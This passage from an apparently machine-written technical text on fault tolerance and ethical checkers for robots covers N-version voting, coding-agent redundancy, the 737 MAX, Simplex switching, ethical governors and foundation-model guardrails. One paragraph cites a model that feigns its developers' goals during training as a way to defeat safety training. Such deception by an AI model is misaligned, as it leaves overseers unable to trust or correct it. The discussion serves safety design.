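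Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs had used methods similar to their critics' and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Bishop suggests that the launch problem may be close to a worst case. The launch decision combines many conditions, so an error in one often has no effect unless the others expose it. These hidden errors tend to surface together because every program receives the same input.

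Voting can still improve reliability when programs do not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that three-way voting made the Knight–Leveson programs about 19 times more reliable on average. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made them several hundred times more reliable. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2 times to 64 times, depending on the conditions simulated.

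Littlewood and colleagues concluded that developers can hardly tell in advance how large the gain from redundancy will be. This makes it hard for a team to choose between paying for three ordinary programs and paying for one very good one.

### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. (They put the number of programs that failed in the 1986 experiment at 24, but the original results show 21.)

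On one million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large for a long, thin triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the work of several agents.

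Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful.

But the average partly reflects one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, 56% of all single-program failures. Two better programs can easily outvote it.

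Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. No group of three failed more than 419 times, and 5,452 groups failed at least once. If all of those groups had failed 419 times, the average across all groups would have been 132, almost exactly the reported figure. Three programs picked at random would therefore probably have had either no failures or nearly all the shared ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It tests programs from 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems and counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. Of the programs that passed a basic check, 88% were correct. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five to 91%.

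These gains are less than half of what they would have been if the programs' errors were independent. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt made very little difference. Even the best pair of models was correct 97% of the time, slightly less often than the better of the two alone.

The study left out the largest models, and newer ones may behave differently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which would favour redundancy, but Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A team that wants to rely on several models should therefore measure how often those particular models fail together.

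### AI safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine methods for keeping AI models from causing harm, but these methods can share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI model, or on supervision from a weaker system. In their analysis, the same five conditions could defeat all three. One is that the model pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Another is that judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it.

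Some combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for concepts such as honesty inside the model and adjust them. Dung and Mai found only one condition that could make both fail, which is that the model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations. Six of the seven methods have that weakness.

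This analysis is based on the researchers' judgment rather than measured failures, and their text and table are inconsistent about whether one method is vulnerable to deception. Two methods can also share a weakness without failing in the same case. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to count three similar training methods as three independent safeguards.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Correlated failures do not justify relying on a single channel. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists contributing factors from the official Indonesian report, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the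 aircraft had two.

The day before the crash, the sensor on the same aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, seems to have been crucial in helping the crew. The same sequence began again on the next day's flight.

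The redundancy was missing because Boeing had rated the hazard too low. AirInsight quotes the report's finding that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS movement as "Major", which did not require more rigorous analysis. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators found the assumptions about the crew's response incorrect.

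In effect, Boeing's analysis counted the pilots as a second barrier. But the bad sensor that weakened the first barrier also set off a stall warning and false airspeed and altitude alerts, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

World of Aviation reports that Boeing said MCAS would compare both sensors in future. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but that doesn't matter if the software can safely do nothing when they disagree.

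### When every channel has the same wrong rule

The programming experiments used a reference program to determine which answers were correct. Ethical decisions have no equivalent reference, and the people who write the rules may be mistaken.

Waymo's software gave too much weight to getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Suppose three separate teams had each written a planner that perfectly implemented a specification with this weighting. All three planners would have driven past the stopped bus, and a vote among them would have approved the decision unanimously. Bishop calls this "high conformity to the wrong specification". Engineers who saw the agreement might even have become more confident in the decision.

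Diversity can catch some errors in a specification. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a simple reactor-protection system. All the faults that testing found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of them appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the same words differently, so comparing the programs could reveal them. Comparison would not reveal a rule that is clear but wrong, because the teams would all interpret it the same way.

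The hospital therefore needs people with different backgrounds to write its rules. As in the search for hazards, engineers could work separately from nurses and former patients. The hospital could then compare the two sets of rules before anyone writes software. This costs far less than a second planner and could catch errors that a second planner would repeat.

### When the channels disagree about principle

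Another problem arises when the channels follow different ethical principles, as they might in the earlier choice between options A, B and C for passing a cyclist.

Suppose a car has three planners that vote on options A, B and C for passing a cyclist. The first minimises total risk and votes for A. The second protects the worst-off person and votes for B. The third equalises risks, which both B and C do, so it votes for the safer of the two, B. The car takes option B. If the third planner is replaced with one that prioritises the passenger, it votes for A, and A wins. The outcome depends on which principles the designers chose to include, even though no component has malfunctioned in either case.

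A majority is useful evidence about a fact when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they do not all make the same mistakes. If two out of three sensors detect a person, there probably is one. But when planners disagree about how to share risk, the outvoted planner hasn't made a factual error, so the vote doesn't show that its principle was wrong.

A vote among a car's planners differs from a democratic vote on a matter of principle because the designers choose all the planners, whereas citizens cast their own votes. The planners' vote would be easier to defend as a compromise if cyclists, passengers and other affected people had helped choose the principles.

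Even when the channels share a goal, voting can prevent the system from achieving it. Suppose the hospital robot has three planners, all designed to get help for the person on the floor. The first proposes staying with the person, the second proposes driving on and calling staff, and the third proposes driving on and sounding an alarm. If the robot takes a separate vote on staying, calling staff, and sounding the alarm, each action loses two to one. The robot then drives on without calling staff or sounding an alarm, which none of the planners proposed.

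Bishop describes a similar problem in railway signalling. When two trains approach a junction, it is safe to stop either one and let the other pass, but the channels must agree on which to stop. Voting on each signal separately may produce an inconsistent set, so the channels need to vote on complete plans. If the hospital robot's planners voted this way, each of the three plans would get one vote and there would still be no decision.

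Disagreement between channels is more useful as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. This works because a red light is normally safe. When the hospital robot's planners disagree, stopping may harm the patient in the theatre, so the designers must decide in advance what the robot does next. It could ask the control room, but the person there is another channel that can fail.

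### The hospital robot's shared camera

Suppose the hospital robot's planner and checker use the same camera, and each misses a person on the floor in 1 case in 50. If a blanket makes the person look like laundry in the image, both components may miss the person.

The table compares four arrangements using the beta-factor model. As before, the robot comes across ten people a year, and a quarter of those it misses suffer serious harm. All the figures are invented.

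| Arrangement | Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss the person | Expected serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | Not applicable | 1 in 50 | Every 20 years |
| Checker using the same camera | 50% | About 1 in 100 | Every 40 years |
| Checker using a heat sensor | 10% | About 1 in 430 | Every 170 years |
| Checker with fully independent failures | 0% | 1 in 2,500 | Every 1,000 years |

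If the checker uses the same camera, it only halves the risk, whereas multiplying the two failure rates would predict a 50-fold reduction. A checker with a heat sensor reduces the risk much more, but still far less than if the failures were independent, because thick blankets can make both sensors fail.

The hospital can test for this before it relies on the checker. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. The hospital's equivalent is to show the checker 100 people the planner has missed and 100 people chosen without regard to the planner. If the checker misses 50 of the first group and two of the second, the ratio is 25. A ratio near 1 would suggest independent failures, but with only two misses in the second group, the hospital would need a larger test to be sure.

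The camera may not be the only thing the two components have in common:

- They may draw power from the same battery, so one electrical fault stops both.
- Their developers may have trained both on images of healthy volunteers lying on clean floors, so both struggle with a patient tangled in bedding.
- They may use the same floor map, so both treat a new waiting area as a storeroom.
- The same software update may change both on the same night.

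Updates can also create a common failure where none existed. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that sorted computer traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but its answers on 784 of the 170,603 test cases went from right to wrong. If a robot's camera software had been compensating for a weakness in its heat sensor, a similar change could remove that protection even as the camera's average score improved. The hospital should therefore retest the planner and checker together after every update.

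Adding a checker can also make the robot stop needlessly more often. Suppose either component can stop the robot, and each does so needlessly on 1 run in 100. If those errors are independent, the robot will stop needlessly on about 1 run in 50, sometimes while carrying urgent blood. A needless call to staff does less harm, so the designers could let either component call staff but require stronger evidence before the robot stops.

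A better sensor will not help if the planner and checker share a bad rule. The hospital's rule lets the robot pass slowly when staff are already with the person on the floor. Suppose the designers define "staff" as any adult standing or kneeling nearby. A visitor kneeling beside a collapsed relative would then count as staff. The camera and heat sensor would both detect two people, and the planner and checker would both let the robot drive past. A large call button on the robot's side would let the visitor call for help without relying on that rule.

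## Checking a decision before the machine acts

The hospital robot's planner, its primary controller, is too complex to test in every situation it might meet. Besides improving it, the designers can assume it will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler checker that accepts, blocks or replaces each command before it reaches the wheels. If every command must pass through the checker, and the checker is simple enough to analyse thoroughly, the robot can be safe even when the planner outputs an unsafe command.

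### The Simplex architecture

The classic version of this arrangement is the **Simplex architecture**. It supplements the primary controller with a backup controller, which is less capable but which engineers have verified, and a decision module, which determines which of the two is in charge. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier and argues that machine learning makes it more important, because nobody can fully verify a controller that learns.

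The decision module relies on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is **admissible** if it breaks no safety limit. It is **recoverable** if the backup controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall 10 centimetres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the robot cannot stop in time.

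Let $x$ be the machine's current state, $u$ the action the primary controller proposes, $f(x,u)$ the state one time step later, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of recoverable states. The switching rule is:

$$\text{accept } u \text{ only if } f(x,u) \in \mathcal{R}; \text{ otherwise hand control to the backup.}$$

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, because every accepted action and every action of the backup controller leaves it recoverable. The machine therefore never reaches an inadmissible state, however bad the primary controller's proposals are. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds the condition that the decision module and the backup controller run correctly.

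A cruder rule uses only the current state and not the proposed action. It hands over control whenever the state is within a safety margin of the edge of $\mathcal{R}$, where the margin is the furthest the state could move in one time step. This is easier to compute, but it takes control away from the primary controller even when that controller was about to brake.

The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the state was recoverable, the robot could repeatedly lurch forwards and brake beside a patient. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore proposes keeping the backup controller in charge for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to stabilise.

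### Stopping distance in the corridor

For the hospital robot, the simplest backup controller is one that brakes. The following figures are invented. The robot travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a command to brake. From speed $v$, with response time $t$ and deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$D(v) = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

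to stop. At full speed that is 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 metres. The checker examines a new proposal every tenth of a second, during which the robot covers 0.15 metres. Suppose somebody is lying 1.8 metres ahead and the planner, which has taken the person for laundry, keeps proposing full speed.

| Distance now | Distance after the proposed step | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 m | 1.65 m | 1.425 m | Accept |
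| 1.65 m | 1.50 m | 1.425 m | Accept |
| 1.50 m | 1.35 m | 1.425 m | Block and brake |

The robot stops 7.5 centimetres from the person. If the planner had proposed at the start to speed up to 1.7 metres per second, the checker would have blocked it because the robot would have needed 1.785 metres to stop and would have been only 1.64 metres from the person. It would have done so even though no harm would have occurred in that tenth of a second.

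The calculation is short enough to check by hand, but its result is reliable only if the numbers in it are accurate. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only half the assumed rate, it hits the person at about 1 metre per second, even though the checker has followed its rule exactly.

It also depends on what the designers count as safe. If someone is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot at full speed would have to brake when they are about 4.1 metres away to be sure of stopping before they reach it, so it would hardly ever reach full speed in a busy corridor. If the robot were moving at 0.5 metres per second, it would need only about 1.4 metres. A checker that can substitute a slower action is therefore more useful here than one that can only stop the robot.

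Recoverable states are harder to work out for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One thoroughly verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switch in advance. The other calculates during operation where the backup would take the machine and keeps the latest safe path available, without assuming that the backup has been verified. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes other designs that check whole sequences of commands as the machine runs, and use stored safe sequences if the calculation takes too long. It concludes that a switching rule can only be as good as the designers' account of which states the backup can recover from.

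The braking check has a more basic limitation. If the planner steers around the person collapsed in the corridor and drives on without calling for help, the checker accepts every step because the robot touches nobody.

### Arkin's governor: prohibitions and obligations

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an **ethical governor** for military robots that can use lethal force. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a component that suppresses, restricts or transforms a lethal action until it falls within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

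Arkin's governor lets the robot fire only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it, so the robot holds fire when neither applies. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) explain in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* that Arkin and colleagues paired the governor with an "ethical adapter", which changes the robot's later behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. They also describe a governor by Dennis and Fisher that has a separate component for each concern, such as safety, privacy, dignity or politeness.

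Holding fire is a sensible default for an armed robot because the robot itself then kills nobody. A hospital robot has no such default, since doing nothing may leave someone without help. Its obligations are also harder to enforce than its prohibitions. To enforce "never drive within 30 centimetres of a person on the floor", the checker only has to examine the proposed movement. To enforce "call staff within ten seconds", it has to detect that the planner has not proposed the call. Filtering proposals is not enough for this, so the checker also needs its own way to detect the person and its own access to the radio. SLEEC rules often contain obligations of this kind.

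### A layer that predicts consequences

Another approach is to predict what each action would lead to and judge the result. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, put an **ethical layer** on top of an ordinary robot controller. It works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** The layer takes the behaviour the controller proposes and adds alternatives.
2. **Predict.** It simulates each alternative, using models of the robot, the people nearby and the surroundings.
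3. **Evaluate.** It compares the predicted outcomes with a set of ethical rules, then makes the controller carry out one behaviour or forbids another. If no alternative is acceptable, it generates more.
4. **Interpret.** It turns the result into an explanation that a person without technical training can follow.

In one example, a robot is about to open the door to room 221, and the simulation predicts that the door will hit someone. Besides blocking the action, the layer can produce a better one that the planner may never have generated, such as warning the person first.

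Vanderelst and Winfield accept that designers could spread these functions through the main controller, but give practical reasons for keeping them separate. Engineers can inspect the layer on its own, reuse it on other robots and consult its records after an accident. They can also give different users different ethical settings, which is convenient, but an attacker could change those settings. In four experiments with two humanoid robots, the layer enabled one robot to keep the other, which stood in for a human, from harm. The layer's rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

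They also argue that simulation avoids the need for an exhaustive hazard analysis, because the robot models hazards as they arise. This is true only of hazards that the simulation can represent. A simulator that models walls, bodies and speeds can predict a collision with a patient, but it can predict that the patient will feel abandoned only if someone has already identified that hazard and added it to the simulation.

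### One robot, two people to rescue

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when the rules do not settle a choice. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One robot had a "consequence engine" and headed for a goal. The others stood in for people and could not detect the hole.

Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous the outcome would be for everyone. In the paper's illustration, falling into the hole scores 10, a slow collision 4 and safety 0. If all the robot's actions leave the human equally safe, it picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the one least dangerous for the human. For example, if standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, while moving ahead and to the right scores 4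 for both, the robot moves and risks a collision.

When one "human", played by another robot, was in danger, the robot succeeded in every run. It drove into the other robot's path, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, in 33 runs. The robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, which corresponds to 16 runs with one rescue, three with two, and 14 with none. Gizmodo, quoting New Scientist, also gives the figure of 14. In one run shown step by step in the paper, the robot tried to rescue both, reached neither in time, and then carried on to its goal. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) described another failed run as having "really great dithering".

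The "humans" started at equal distances from the hole, so the rule gave no reason to prefer either. The successes came from noise. When one of these robots happened to set off slightly earlier, the engine detected the danger to it first, which broke the tie.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is reasonable if the rule would favour one kind of person over another. But the robot also lacked the ability to stick to a choice, which is much less controversial. The engine started afresh every half second, with no memory of whom the robot had set out to save. This helped when there was one "human", because it corrected errors in the predictions, but with two it probably contributed to the dithering. If the robot had picked one at random and committed to the rescue, it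 would have treated both equally and would probably have saved someone in most runs.

The robot also relied heavily on outside help. An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulation. The researchers had built the hole into the robot's model of the world, whereas a robot in a hospital would have to detect hazards itself.

### Proving what the layer will do

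Thirty-three runs can show that a checker sometimes fails, but not that it never will. Formal verification aims for the stronger result by proving that a program has a stated property. One method, model checking, uses software to examine every possible run of a program.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine. Model checking needs a limited number of possible states, so they rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

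The main properties checked were about the robot's "beliefs", meaning statements stored in its software. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole. Another property checked was that the engine selects an action predicted to end with a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to end the same way.

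They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because people sometimes fell in when it lay between them and the robot that needed to reach them.

The proof that the robot would save either human from danger if it had a safe path is less impressive than it looks. A robot with two people to save might be expected to fail one of them, but Dennis and colleagues explain that whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole happened to lie between the robot and the second human. The robot then had no safe path to that human, so the guarantee did not apply. A different rule for choosing among equally good moves could have changed the result.

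The proofs also apply to the rebuilt program, not to the code that ran on the wheeled robots. Because they concern the robot's beliefs, they would remain valid even if its sensors were wrong. If the hospital robot mistakes a person under a blanket for laundry, it never believes that anyone is in danger, so a guarantee of this kind does not protect that person.

### An ethical controller for trains and factories

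Trentesaux and Karnouskos combine rules and prediction in an "ethical controller" for industrial machines. In normal operation, it works like an ordinary safety filter, for example by capping the machine's speed. In an emergency its designers foresaw, it applies their rules, and if these leave several options or none, it compares possible actions in a simulation of the machine and its surroundings. In an emergency they did not foresee, it simulates a set of default responses and picks the best. When it relies on simulation, it records the reasons for its choice so that people can review the decision and turn it into a rule.

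The first example is a driverless train with 90 passengers that catches fire in a tunnel. The second is a factory with 37 workers where two fires start at once, a situation the designers had not planned for.

| Emergency | Response | Simulated casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop immediately | 27 |
| Train | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 6 |
| Train | Stop 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 7 |
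| Factory | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 9 |
| Factory | Also direct everyone to the west exit | 5 |
| Factory | Also direct everyone to the east exit | 25 |
| Factory | Also direct everyone to the north exit | 16 |

The train example is a good argument against treating "stop at once" as automatically safe, but its numbers deserve less weight. Trentesaux and Karnouskos used very simple models of fire and human behaviour, only to illustrate the controller. The model counts people as casualties if they get too hot and leaves out smoke, although the paper gives choking as a reason not to stop in the tunnel. The difference between six and seven casualties is too small to support a choice.

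In the factory example, good advice saves four more people than the plain alarm, but sending everyone to the east exit kills 16 more. The paper does not draw out the risk that, if the simulation were wrong about how the fires spread, the controller could do far more harm than the plain alarm. The alarm is hard to get wrong because it gives no directions and so needs no prediction.

### A governor for a robot arm

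Recent designs use language models to judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built one for a robot arm. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. It reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability $p$ that the task is unacceptable. The governor then calculates a risk score,

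$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,U + 0.2\,V ,$$

where $U$ measures the network's uncertainty and $V$ is the variance of its two probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$. If the score reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The extra terms do not change which tasks the governor can block. $V$ is largest when the network is most certain, so it counteracts $U$, and with only two categories $R$ always increases with $p$. Any threshold on $R$ therefore blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on $p$ alone.

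The network classified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable cases correctly, an accuracy of about 73%. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases, more than a fifth of them, and missed 419 unacceptable cases, about a third. The 2,782 cases appear to be the fifth of the ETHICS descriptions that the researchers held back from training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would judge a robot arm's actions. The researchers also tested the governor on simulated tasks, but these too were written descriptions and involved no physical arm.

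During training, the network's error on the training examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This is a standard sign that a network is memorising instead of learning something general. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but also call the behaviour consistent with a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter would make more false alarms than misses, but this one made more misses. The network is small and old by current standards, so a larger model might do much better, though it would be harder to analyse.

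### Guardrails for robots run by foundation models

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Some robots now use one to interpret instructions and plan, and others use one to produce movements directly. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that such robots need separate checks on what they plan and how they move.

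One design has a "decision gate", which checks a plan before the robot starts, and an "action gate", which limits the robot's movements as they happen. It uses both because a collision filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in a particular situation, while a language model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. Monitors give both gates risk estimates, from separate sensors if possible.

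The gates have to work together. Suppose a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. In the design by Kim and colleagues, the monitors instead set a larger minimum distance from the child, for example 1 metre instead of the usual 0.3, and the action gate enforces it. The robot slows down, takes a wider route and puts the pan down further away. If it cannot keep that distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or refers it to a person.

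The main alternative is to train the model to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but point out that when a trained model fails, nothing stops its mistake from reaching the motors. This is a strong reason to add an outside check, but training still matters because a planner that proposes fewer bad actions leaves fewer for the gates to miss. Kim and colleagues argue for an architecture but do not test it.

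### A comparison with and without a guardrail

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. Their "governance layer" checks each action an AI agent proposes against a written policy, then monitors the robot as it carries the action out. It can interrupt the action, help the robot recover or hand over to a person.

The layer intercepted 96.2% of actions that the policy did not authorise. When conditions drifted after an action had begun, the robot continued unsafely in every trial without the layer and in 22.2% of trials with it. The robot recovered, without breaking the policy, in 90.7% of cases.

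The improvement looks especially large because it starts from 100%, and a system with no means of detecting drift was bound to fail. A comparison with five other designs, including two modelled on existing guardrails for robots, is more informative. The designs that checked actions beforehand did so equally well, but only the new layer kept monitoring during execution. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose then, while the others detected none.

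Approving a plan once is therefore not enough. The hospital robot's route may be clear when it sets off and blocked half a minute later. The braking check can catch this because it runs ten times a second, but a gate that approves only the plan "take the blood to theatre" cannot. Qin and colleagues tested their layer in a simulation they designed, so the rates could be quite different in a real corridor. In that simulation, the robot still carried on unsafely in more than one case in five.

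### Is the checker simple enough to trust?

The case for a checker depends on the checker being easier to trust than the planner. This is plausible for braking but less so for ethical rules, which require the checker to recognise more of the situation.

| Rule for the hospital robot | What the checker must detect | A simple way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before touching anything | An object and its distance | A laser scanner, with a bumper behind it |
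| Call staff to a person on the floor | That the object is a person, and has not just knelt to tie a shoe | A heat sensor and a timer, with some false alarms |
| Pass slowly if staff are already helping | Who is staff, and what they are doing | Badges that transmit a signal, though a badge does not show that its wearer is helping |
| Stop sending images once help arrives | Whether help has arrived | Cut the images off after one minute unless staff ask for more |

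A checker for the first rule does not need to distinguish a patient from a pile of laundry, because the robot should hit neither. A checker for the third rule must interpret its surroundings nearly as well as the planner does. If it relies on the planner's own camera software, it is exposed to a common-cause failure, in which the same software error causes the planner's mistake and keeps the checker from catching it. Designers can get around this problem, as in the fourth rule, by replacing a condition that is hard to detect with one that is easy to detect, although this sometimes cuts off images that staff still need.

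Prediction is also difficult because it requires models. To check braking, the designers need a model of the robot's brakes. Vanderelst and Winfield's layer needs a model of human behavior as well. They call building one a daunting challenge, but expect it to be easier for specific settings such as a factory floor.

A guardrail can make the same mistakes as the model it checks, even when the two are separate components. Kim and colleagues want the two to share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. They admit that this is hard when the guardrail is itself a foundation model, because models from different companies may share much of their training data.

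*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off in which guardrails that cover more situations enforce their limits more weakly. The hospital can use both broad and narrow guardrails, as long as nobody confuses the two. The braking check can override any other command to the wheels. A language model that looks for signs of distress can call a nurse, but the hospital should not rely on it to prevent a collision.

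### Blocking too much

A checker's false alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most of what a planner proposes is acceptable. Suppose the hospital robot's planner makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them unacceptable, and its checker has the same error rates as the robot-arm governor. The checker would block about seven of the ten unacceptable proposals and about 214 of the 990 acceptable ones. Around 97% of its interventions would be needless, and the staff would probably switch it off.

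Kim and colleagues warn that if each gate applies its own strictest standard, the caution accumulates until the robot can hardly act. Checks also take time. If a large model needs one second to judge a plan, a robot moving at full speed travels 1.5 metres before the answer arrives. Kim and colleagues suggest the action gate make the robot more cautious while it waits, for instance by slowing it down.

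Instead of blocking an action, a checker can change it as little as possible. Batzorig and colleagues choose the action $u$ that minimises

$$(u - u_0)^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u) ,$$

where $u_0$ is the action the planner proposed, $\Psi$ measures how far $u$ breaks the norms, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the checker corrects it. This avoids abrupt stops, but it can also permit violations. Suppose the robot may pass a patient at no more than 0.5 metres per second and the planner proposes 1.5. If $\Psi$ is the excess speed and $\eta$ is 1, the best compromise is 1 metre per second, which is still twice the limit. The checker enforces the limit fully only if $\eta$ is at least 2. Such a formula is therefore better suited to preferences, such as keeping the noise down, than to limits that the robot must never exceed.

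Batzorig and colleagues developed the method because governors usually judge one action or a short plan at a time and can miss harm that builds up. A robot that passes a ward once at night barely disturbs the patients, but 40 passes may keep them awake, even if each pass is acceptable on its own. Ramnauth and colleagues make a similar point about conversation, where a system can drift by small steps into giving advice it should not give. Their checker supervised conversations in home autism therapy and in schools, but they do not claim formal guarantees for it, partly because social norms are hard to state precisely.

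### Proof has become cheaper, but someone still writes the rule

Until recently, formally verifying one program could take experts years, which was a strong reason to keep checkers tiny. AI has sharply reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so developers did not have to go through every line.

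Designers can therefore verify larger checkers than before, and perhaps some of the software around them. But each proof covers only the properties and conditions it states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover crashes and similar failures, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer. They do not show that the libraries do what their users want.

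Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point does not depend on that. Metz likewise reports in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

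For the hospital robot, a proof could establish that the checker never accepts a movement that would leave the robot too close to stop. This would be valuable because it would rule out a programming error in the component that protects people from the wheels, but the proof would still assume a dry floor. A second proof could establish that the robot always passes slowly when staff are with the person on the floor. That proof would still be valid if the designers had defined "staff" loosely enough to include visitors.

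## Fallback states and human takeover

When the checker takes control from the planner in the braking example, the hospital robot stops just short of the person on the floor. Standing still is its **fallback state**, the condition a machine moves to when it can no longer operate normally. Designers of ground vehicles usually choose this state, and it is often a good choice, but a stationary machine can block an ambulance or delay a transfusion. Designers can instead have the machine hand the decision to a person, who may not be ready to make it.

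### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have three main terms for how a system responds to a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed how publications on cars use them and found rough agreement on these meanings:

- A **fail-operational** system keeps providing its function. An example is a car with two steering motors, either of which can steer alone.
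- A **fail-degraded** system keeps going with reduced performance. The hospital robot might lose its camera and continue at a crawl, using a laser scanner.
- A **fail-safe** system moves to a defined safe state and usually stops providing its function.

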